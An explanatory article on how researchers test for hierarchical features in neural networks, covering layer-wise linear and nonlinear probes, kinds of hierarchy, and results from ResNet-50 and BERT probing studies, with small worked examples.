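# Testing for hierarchical features in neural networks with probes and encoding models

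## What would it mean for a network to build its features in stages?

Hierarchical features are properties of an input that a deep neural network works out in steps, simple ones early and abstract ones later. The idea is a standard explanation of why deep networks perform well. Researchers test it mainly by training small models on a network's activations, one layer at a time, to see which properties of the input show up in which layers. This is difficult largely because the word "hierarchy" covers several quite different arrangements, and because what such a test measures differs from what people conclude from it.

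### Layers, activations and features

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. The numbers a layer's units produce for a given input are their activations, and together they form the layer's activation vector.

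Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The nonlinear function lets a chain of layers draw distinctions that no single layer could draw from the raw input. A deep network can therefore compute things in steps, and it is natural to suppose that training leads it to do so.

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) gave the usual account for images. Units in the first layer respond to edges at particular places and angles, the second layer detects small arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. For language, the stages run from individual words, to how words group into phrases and clauses, to who did what to whom. In their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton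 offered this kind of combination as their explanation of why depth helps. The idea is now accepted widely enough that *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on decoding what people see from recordings of their brains, covers it in one sentence of background with two citations.

"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers who study a network's internal mechanisms often use the word for something inside the network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's units. The other meaning, which is more useful for testing a hierarchy, is a property of the input that someone can label without looking at the network, such as the angle of an edge or the part of speech of a word. If the labels came from the network itself, the test would be circular.

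One design complicates the picture of a chain. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling, as

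$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector for the token, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, which moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of its block of ordinary nonlinear units. Someone who studies "layer 12" of a transformer is usually studying $h_{12}$, a sum that still contains everything the earlier layers added, apart from what some layer has since cancelled out. Neighbouring layers therefore have most of their content in common. It also follows, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress, that any layer can take its input directly from any earlier one. A unit in layer 20 may work straight from the initial token vector. Its layer number sets a ceiling on how much processing came before it and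 is a poor count of how much actually did.

Adding to a vector also suggests an alternative to building features in stages. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that groups of successive layers in such networks refine their estimates of the same features, and that the level of abstraction changes only between groups. In the image networks they discussed, a change in the size of the vector marks the boundary between groups. A standard transformer keeps the vector the same size throughout, so its design doesn't indicate where one level would end and the next begin. Both accounts can apply to the same network. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, argued that residual networks tend to form new representations in their first layers and refine them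 in the higher ones.

### Three kinds of hierarchy

Even if a network builds its features in stages, those stages could be of different kinds. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) distinguished three in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, because they needed to settle which kind they meant before they could interpret an experiment on predicting brain activity.

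- In a *compositional hierarchy*, higher-level features need more nonlinear processing steps than lower-level ones.
- In an *entailment hierarchy*, lower-level features are necessary inputs to the computation of higher-level ones.
- In an *integration hierarchy*, later features pool over a wider part of the input than earlier ones.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how these can differ. Its input is an image of four pixels, each on (1) or off (0). Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Layer 1 has four units: A and D from the table below, plus two helpers, P (pixels 3 and 4 are both on) and Q (at least one of pixels 3 and 4 is on). Layer 2 has two units, B and C.

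| Feature | Holds when | Rule | Nonlinear steps | Pixels involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pixels 1 and 2 are both on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | exactly one of pixels 3 and 4 is on | Q − P ≥ 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | pixels 1 and 2 are both on, or pixels 3 and 4 are | A + P ≥ 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | any pixel is on | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1 | 1 | 4 |

B needs its two steps. A single threshold unit would have to fire for pixel 3 alone and for pixel 4 alone, but stay at 0 for a blank image. Any weights that achieve this also make it wrongly fire when both pixels are on. A similar argument applies to C.

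B takes more steps than A, so the two form a compositional hierarchy. There is no entailment between them, because removing unit A would leave B unchanged, and no integration, because both involve two pixels. D and A form only an integration hierarchy, because D involves twice as many pixels but takes the same single step. Only C is related to A in all three ways.

A plain chain of layers tends to produce all three kinds of hierarchy together. In an image network where each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, a deeper unit covers more of the picture, has more nonlinear steps behind it, and gets its input only from the layers below. Perhaps for that reason, people often treat the three kinds as one. The word "hierarchy" causes the same trouble in neuroscience. In *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) counted at least four uses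 of it for the visual system alone, concluded that the concept looks ill defined, and asked for more specific terms.

### Clusters inside clusters

Language researchers often use "hierarchical" in another sense, the one most easily confused with stages. Each sentence in a test set produces an activation vector at a given layer, which can be treated as a point in space. The points may form two large clusters, such as singular and plural subjects, with smaller clusters inside each, such as past and present tense. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) describe nested clusters of this kind in some layers of the language model BERT. *H-Probes* (2026) concerns a related case, in which language models' activations reproduce the shape of a tree, including the depth of its nodes and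 the distances between them.

Nested clusters in a single layer's activations don't show which feature the network computed first. Imagine a layer with two units. The first is 10 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the second is 1 for past tense and 0 for present. The four kinds of sentence sit at (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), which form two distant clusters, each split into two close ones. The clusters nest only because 10 is much larger than 1. The network may have computed both values in the same step, without using either to compute the other.

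Processing in stages can also produce a layer with no nesting. The four-pixel network computes C from A, but its second layer contains only B and C. That layer has identical activations for an image with only pixels 1 and 2 on and an image with only pixels 3 and 4 on. A holds for only one of these images, so the second layer lacks the information needed to form clusters by A.

### Probes, encoding models and similarity analysis

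Researchers have three main tools for testing this. A *probe*, or decoder, is a separate model trained to predict a feature, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. An *encoding model* predicts the activations from a set of features, to measure how much of the layer's activity those features explain. *Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems, or two layers, by giving both the same inputs, computing for each a table of the distances between its responses, and comparing the tables.

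Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, use "probe" both for decoders, which predict features from activations, and for encoders, which predict activations from features. They note that nearly all probes of artificial networks have been decoders, and the word usually has that narrower meaning. They define a probe as the best mapping between activations and features, *subject to constraints on the form of the mapping*. A linear probe, for instance, can only take a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold, and what counts as "readable" from a layer depends on that limit.

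### Presence, order and dependence

With a probe in hand, an investigator can make three claims about features A and B, each stronger than the one before.

*Presence* is the claim that some probe of a stated type can predict A from layer $\ell$'s activations, on inputs it has not seen, better than by guessing. The type must be stated because, in a plain chain of layers, if a probe of unlimited power succeeds on a late layer, some such probe must also succeed on every earlier one, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. Each layer works only from the one before, so it cannot contain information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". The light reaching the eye already determines which objects are in view, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects.

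*Order* is the claim that A becomes readable before B. To test it, researchers pick an accuracy threshold and compare the first layers at which the probes for A and B reach it. Most layer-by-layer studies report this comparison. St-Yves and colleagues call a property that changes steadily along a sequence of visual areas a "representation gradient", and they say nobody knows whether the familiar gradients are hierarchies in any meaningful sense.

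*Dependence* is the claim that the network uses its earlier-layer representation of A to compute B. Olah and colleagues call a later unit that relies on a particular earlier one its "client". A circle detector, for example, is a client of curve detectors. In the image classifier they studied, a car detector combines features from earlier layers, with windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. B can depend on A without being more abstract than A. Olah and colleagues also describe curve detectors that the network builds mostly from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, which resembles Greff and colleagues' refinement about as much as it resembles the edges-to-objects story.

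In the four-pixel network, the order in which features become readable doesn't show which features depend on each other. A linear probe is a single threshold unit, so it can read A perfectly from the raw pixels, but it needs layer 1 to read B and C perfectly. B and C have their own units only in layer 2, but the probe does the last step itself, which is why probes can find features before the network has finished computing them. B and C therefore look the same on this test, each becoming readable one layer after A, even though the network computes C from A and B does not depend on A.

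Whether C depends on A is determined by how a particular network is wired, even though C seems to contain A by definition. Another network could give layer 1 four different units, each checking whether at least one of two pixels is on, for the pairs 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. C holds exactly when all four units are on, so this network gets C right for every image although none of its units computes A. A linear probe still finds A in the pixels and C one layer later.

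A single verb can turn a claim about the order in which features appear into a claim that later features depend on earlier ones. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) studies sentence patterns such as the one in "she gave him a book". It finds that activations for different patterns separate into clusters in the middle layers, and concludes that BERT "progressively builds hierarchical representations". The clusters are evidence of when the patterns become distinguishable, but the word "builds" also implies something about what the network makes them from, which requires a different kind of evidence.

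Which claim an investigator needs depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues, who survey interpretability for AI safety, accept probes for detecting that some information is present. A filter that flags signs of deceptive intent in a model's activations needs little more than that. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing the model needs evidence of dependence, because a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and an edit there would change nothing. Knowing only the order in which features appear can mislead her. If B appears right after A and she takes A for its ingredient, she may work on A while the network computes B without using it. The explanation of depth that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton gave also needs dependence, because it holds only if later layers make their features out of the earlier ones.

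## How does a layer-wise probe work, and what did the first studies find?

The usual way to look for stages in a trained network is to train the same small classifier separately on each layer's activations and compare how well the classifiers do. For example, someone could use this method to look for where in a language model the activations begin to show whether a word is a noun or a verb.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed from here on.
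2. Run labelled inputs through it (here, words whose part of speech is already marked) and save the activation vector at every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer to predict the labels from that layer's activation vectors.
4. Score each probe on inputs that it did not train on.
5. Plot the scores against depth.

Researchers freeze the network because it could otherwise learn the feature from the probe's labels, and the probe would then detect a feature that its own training had introduced. They test the probe on held-out inputs because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training examples.

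The simplest probe is linear. For an activation vector $h_k$ at layer $k$, it outputs

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible label and $b$ one constant for each. Every row yields a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus the constant. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 and can stand for probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for noun, verb and adjective become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the probability of the correct label as high as possible, on average, on a logarithmic scale. This training problem is convex, meaning that it has no second-best solutions in which to get stuck. A poor score at layer 3 is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky training run.

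Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each. He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low on its own. Comparing layers solves part of the problem, because everything except the layer stays the same.

### Object classes in image networks

Belinkov traces probing back to two groups that trained classifiers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the layer-by-layer version for image networks, and the name "probe", in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without affecting what they measure.

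When each layer receives only the previous layer's output, later layers can't add information about the input, so Alain and Bengio focused on how easy the information is to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone get away in time. A linear probe measures this ease of use, since it succeeds only where a weighted sum is enough to tell the classes apart.

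Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, to predict the same 1,000 object classes as the network. The probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the pixels, which is close to guessing. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once between blocks, from 76% to 77%. A second network, Inception v3, showed the same smooth improvement.

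Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because the training objective doesn't require block 5's activations to be linearly separable. Training strongly pushes only the activations just before the final layer to be so, since that layer is a linear classifier. The steady improvement at block 5 is a by-product, and they took it as a sign that the network works in a somewhat "greedy" way, with each layer making some progress toward the answer.

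The ResNet-50 figures also bear on a question that Alain and Bengio raised, whether layers build new features or refine old ones. The network has four groups of blocks, and at the start of each new group the grid of image positions shrinks while the number of channels (separate feature maps) grows. According to Greff and colleagues, the level of abstraction should change only at those borders. The probe error falls by 0.63 between the first block and the last, with about 0.53 of the drop inside the groups. The error changes almost not at all across the first two borders (0.88 to 0.87, then 0.76 to 0.77) and drops by 0.10 across the third. Refinement would produce steady progress inside a group, but so would a series of small steps that build new features, and a probe for one feature cannot distinguish the two.

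Two practical points in the paper affect how to read such curves. First, early layers of image networks have so many units that a probe can be bigger than the network. One layer in ResNet-50 has 28 × 28 positions with 256 channels each, or about 200,000 activations, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, which cuts this to 256,000 weights but discards where things were in the image. For Inception v3 they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer and acknowledged that no simple choice was fair to every layer. Second, a curve can improve with depth before the network has learned anything. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers.

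Probes were also useful for debugging. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately oversized 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. It trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, a problem hidden by the network's overall performance.

All of these probes predicted one feature, the object class, but measuring the order of features requires at least two. Alain and Bengio noted that the same probes would work with other labels. Language researchers already had many other labels, because linguists had spent decades annotating sentences.

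### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language-processing software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged each word with its part of speech, a second used the tags to parse the sentence, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to what they referred to. By 2018 there were signs that trained networks had a similar layout. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared language models of three designs. In all three, they found word structure (such as endings) at the input layer, local syntax in the lower layers, and longer-range relations such as pronoun reference near the top. They compared this layering to that of image networks. In one four-layer model, the bottom layer gave similar vectors to words in the same phrase, such as "the new international space station". At the top layer, the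 vector for "it" resembled the one for "government", the word it referred to.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick published the most influential test, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, in 2019. BERT is a transformer trained on unlabelled text to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another. It comes in 12-layer and 24-layer versions. They asked whether a model like BERT learns linguistic abstractions or is just very good at summarising which words occur together.

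The eight tasks and the F1 scores in the table come from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by an overlapping team. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 100 is perfect. The "words only" column is for a probe on BERT-large's input embeddings, which contain nothing about the rest of the sentence. The last column is for a probe on a mixture of all the layers.

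| Task | What the probe must predict | Words only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | the word class ("brand" is a noun) | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | the type of phrase ("is a global brand" is a verb phrase) | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | the kind of thing named ("Disney" is an organisation) | 91.8 | 96.5 |
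| Semantic roles | who did what ("Mary pushed John": Mary is the pusher) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | whether two expressions mean the same thing ("Disney" and "it") | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (first of two data sets) | finer properties, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | how two things are connected, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Every task used the same probe design. The probe received the vectors for one or two marked spans of the sentence, condensed each span into a single vector, and passed the result through a small network with a hidden layer, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. It had no access to the other words. So if it labelled "Toronto" as a sports team, BERT must already have added evidence from the rest of the sentence to the vector for "Toronto".

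Tenney, Das and Pavlick then located each task among the layers in two ways. The first used *mixing weights*. For task $\tau$, the probe's input is a weighted sum of a token's vectors at all layers,

$$h_{\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} H^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, layer 0 is the input embedding, and $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale. Training sets the numbers $a_\tau$ together with the rest of the probe, and the softmax makes the weights $s_\tau$ positive with a sum of 1. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$. If layers 0 to 3 get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, it is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

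Mixing weights show which layers a probe uses when it has access to the whole network, which isn't quite the same as where the feature first becomes readable. Neighbouring layers overlap so much that weight can shift from one to the next with little loss of accuracy.

The second method, *cumulative scoring*, deals with this more directly. Here the researchers train a series of probes for each task. The first has only layer 0 to work with, the next has layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full network. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

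$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

where $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ is the probe with access to layers 0 through $\ell$. The *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

Take a network with three layers above the embeddings and a task on which the cumulative scores at layers 0 to 3 are 0.60, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.90. The gains are 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, so the expected layer is

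$$\frac{1(0.20) + 2(0.06) + 3(0.04)}{0.20 + 0.06 + 0.04} = \frac{0.44}{0.30} \approx 1.47$$

If a second task has scores of 0.60, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.90, the same gains come in the opposite order and the expected layer is 2.53. Accuracy starts and ends at the same values on both tasks, but most of the improvement on the second comes at a later layer.

The sum excludes the 0.60 at layer 0 because that score reflects what the words alone reveal, and the question is where the sentence's context starts to help. The size of the total gain doesn't matter either. A task that rises from 0.90 to 0.93 in the same proportions as the first example also gets 1.47, which allows a fair comparison between easy and hard tasks. The drawback is that a layer can get a large share of the credit for a very small improvement.

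The study reported the order as part of speech, then parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Niu, Lu and Penn later calculated in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the expected layers follow this order much more closely than the centres of gravity do. The original study also measured how unevenly each task was spread over the layers, by comparing its weights and gains with an even distribution. This helps in interpreting the averages, because an expected layer of 9 could come from a large gain at layer 9 or from small gains at every layer.

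There are good reasons to take the result seriously. BERT was trained without grammatical labels, and learning to fill in blanks doesn't require part-of-speech tags to become readable in earlier layers than pronoun references. If the model only summarised which words occur together, it would be surprising for these tasks to become readable at different depths, and more surprising for their order to match the one engineers used when they built the steps by hand. Every task also used the same kind of probe, so custom-built classifiers can't explain the differences between tasks.

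In an engineered pipeline, the parser takes the tagger's output as input. Cumulative scores are evidence of order in BERT, but they can't show that its parsing depends on its tagging in this way.

It is also unclear what kind of hierarchy this is. Tenney, Xia and colleagues had replaced ELMo, an earlier language model from Peters' group, with word vectors plus a simple filter covering two words on either side. This reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance on parts of speech, dependencies and the main semantic roles. The gap was larger for coreference and the finer semantic tasks. So the tasks that come late in BERT tend to need words from further away. An integration hierarchy would produce this pattern whether or not the late features also take more nonlinear steps.

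### Sentences that break the order

The order describes averages over many sentences. When Tenney, Das and Pavlick also tracked the probes' predictions layer by layer for individual sentences, the order looked much less strict.

In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organisation (the team) over layers 3 to 7. They had already settled its semantic role, as the thing that got smoked, by layer 2 or 3, although that decision was supposed to come later. The paper concludes that BERT can and often does revise low-level decisions using higher-level information.

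In a second sentence, which starts "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the revisions did follow pipeline order this time. The probes first tagged "today" as a common noun and a date, the obvious guess for the word by itself. They changed the tags to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and organisation in layers 4 and 5, and labelled it as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9.

These traces are good evidence that BERT doesn't process every sentence in the average order. It is harder to show from them that the later information *caused* the revision. The probe's label for "Toronto" may have changed to a team because BERT had encoded that someone beat Toronto, or simply because "playoffs" is in the sentence. The probe's output changes at the same layers either way.

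### Ten tasks on whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) presented the other founding study, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, at the same conference. They used the smaller, 12-layer BERT and a simpler method, training a separate probe on each layer without mixing layers. Each probe received a single vector for the whole sentence, taken from the activations at the marker token that BERT places at the start of every input.

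Their tasks came from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), who built ten for *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, each with 100,000 training sentences, and grouped them as surface, syntactic or semantic. Conneau and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts that a probe could use. For example, long sentences tend to have deep syntax trees, so they sampled sentences to remove the correlation between length and depth. The table lists probe accuracy in per cent, with the score for always giving the most common answer as a baseline.

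| Task | Group | Baseline | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | surface | 20.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | surface | 0.5 | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | syntactic | 50.0 | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 17.9 | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
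| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 5.0 | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 50.0 | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | semantic | 50.0 | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Is the object singular or plural? | semantic | 50.0 | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Has a random noun or verb replaced another? | semantic | 50.0 | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
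| Are two joined clauses in the wrong order? | semantic | 50.0 | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues interpret this as surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The surface pattern is clear for sentence length, where probe accuracy peaks at layer 3 and then falls by more than 25 points. By layer 12, an untrained copy of BERT with random weights beat the trained one on length by 21 points. The researchers argue that training makes the upper layers store more complex information at the expense of simple properties like length. The probe for replaced words is at chance in layer 1 and does best at the last layer, which fits their interpretation.

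The order is less clear in the middle layers, where the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks all peak at layers 6, 7 and 9. Some of this overlap comes from how the tasks were labeled. Conneau and colleagues called the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary", and classed tense and singular or plural as semantic partly because a model that treats words as whole units has no access to their endings. Tense is also a poor test of depth. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, and Conneau and colleagues got 89.1% by averaging word vectors, compared with 90.0% for BERT's best layer.

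Besides running the ten tasks, Jawahar and colleagues grouped short phrases by their activations and measured how well the groups matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1. The match was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 12, which suggests that local phrase structure is clearest in the early layers and fades in later ones.

They also tested agreement between subject and verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. With no misleading noun in between, a probe got the verb's number right 90.9% of the time at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8, the best layer. With one such noun, accuracy rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8. They concluded that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance relations. This is probably their best evidence that depth matters, since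 the grammatical question stays the same and only the difficulty changes. With four misleading nouns, however, even the best layer reached only 48.9%, no better than chance.

A final experiment tested how well BERT's sentence vectors could be rebuilt from the word embeddings plus a label for each word's position. Labels based on the word's place in a syntax tree gave the closest match from layer 5 upward, better than labels based on left-to-right order or on randomly drawn trees.

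Jawahar and colleagues cited the work of Tenney's group as confirmation of their own. The agreement strengthened the case because the two teams had used different tasks, inputs and ways of assigning a task to a layer. The layered picture became the standard summary. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) presents it as established by extensive work for early transformers, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls syntax before semantics the emerging consensus for large language models, though it confirms this only in part. By then, Niu and colleagues had run statistical tests on both 2019 studies and judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

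## How powerful should a probe be?

Alain and Bengio used linear probes, while the probes Tenney's group trained on BERT had a hidden layer. This choice matters a lot for claims about stages, because the same feature in the same network can seem to emerge early, late, or at no particular layer depending on the probe.

### Why an unlimited probe sees nothing emerge

The *mutual information* $I(Y;h)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about a feature $Y$ that go away when someone learns the activations $h$. If a layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, then

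$$I(Y; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; h_\ell)$$

The *data processing inequality*, the theorem behind the problem of decoding from the retina, implies that an unlimited probe's score for any feature could only stay level or fall with depth.

A tiny network illustrates the difficulty. Layer 0 is two random bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Layer 1 keeps both and adds a third unit, their AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The feature to predict is the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

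| $x_1, x_2$ | AND (layer 1 only) | XOR (target) | Linear rule at layer 0: $x_1+x_2 \ge 1$ | Linear rule at layer 1: $x_1+x_2-2\,\mathrm{AND} \ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The two bits determine the XOR, so the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers. A linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right at layer 0, for the same reason that no single threshold unit could compute feature B in the four-pixel network. At layer 1 it gets all four. A probe with two hidden units gets all four at both layers, because one hidden unit can check whether either bit is on and the other whether both are. Since this probe can compute the XOR itself, its accuracy can't show that layer 1 did anything.

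### Simple probes, strong probes and a trade-off

The usual advice is to keep probes simple. Hewitt and Liang gave the reason in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019): a high score might mean that the activations encode the feature, or that the probe has learned the task from its labelled examples. A linear probe can learn less by itself, so more of its success has to come from the activations. (Their control tasks, the subject of the next section, measure how much a probe can learn alone.)

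Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite, which is to use the strongest probe one can train. They start from the idea that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information. Let $T$ be the feature and $R$ a token's activation vector. Then $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains after seeing the vector. Nobody knows $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe's average loss, in bits, can only overstate it:

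$$\text{probe's loss} = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So $H(T)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question is a false choice, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if the information is in them.

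For parts of speech in English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated $H(T)$ at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. The best probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, had a loss of 0.39 bits. By this estimate, context adds 0.16 bits, or about 4% of $H(T)$.

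They also argued that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so looking for syntax in them is, in their word, "nonsensical". The argument assumes that no two tokens in different sentences ever get exactly the same vector, which is very likely when vectors are long lists of real numbers. Each vector then identifies its sentence, and an unlimited probe could recover the sentence and work out any linguistic feature from it. The results of a perfect probe would therefore depend only on facts about English, not on anything specific to BERT.

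The same reasoning applies to layers. The inequality covers a layer as a whole, but most language probes read one token's vector, which can gain information from other tokens through attention. At layer 0 that vector contains only the word and its position. After one round of attention, it probably contains enough information to identify the sentence. An unlimited probe would then show one jump between layers 0 and 1, and no pipeline after that.

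Real probes are far from unlimited in power. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, they estimated that BERT's vectors contained less information about parts of speech than fastText's, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory this can't happen, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so must contain everything in the word's fixed vector. They attribute the result to finite training data, since a probe must learn to extract the word's identity from BERT's vector. Ease of extraction therefore affects the results even when researchers try to ignore it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should define ease of extraction rigorously, and left that to others.

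*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues against choosing a probe for accuracy alone or simplicity alone. Optimising only for accuracy amounts to building a good part-of-speech tagger, which is ordinary engineering. Optimising only for simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's own slot and 0 everywhere else. A one-hot vector contains only the word's identity, but that largely determines easy properties like part of speech, and no other representation makes it so accessible to the simplest probes. Judged by simplicity alone, a one-hot vector would encode more linguistic structure than BERT.

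Comparing layers with very simple probes can be misleading. Layer 0 is the layer most like a one-hot vector, so a simple enough probe will tend to place any feature that depends mainly on the word itself at the bottom of the network, whatever the later layers add.

Pimentel and colleagues proposed to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and keep the *Pareto optimal* ones, meaning those that no other probe beats on both counts. For linear probes they measured complexity by the nuclear norm of the weight matrix $W$, which is the sum of its singular values and roughly captures its size. Training minimises

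$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler probe. For other kinds of probe they shuffled the labels and recorded how well the probe could memorise them, which requires no assumption about its form. The area under the resulting frontier condenses the plot into one number, though they advise against reporting that number without the curve.

In the XOR network, complex probes reach full accuracy on both layers, but simple probes do so only on layer 1. A layer-by-layer study that uses one type of probe can miss this difference completely or mistake it for a difference in the information the layers contain.

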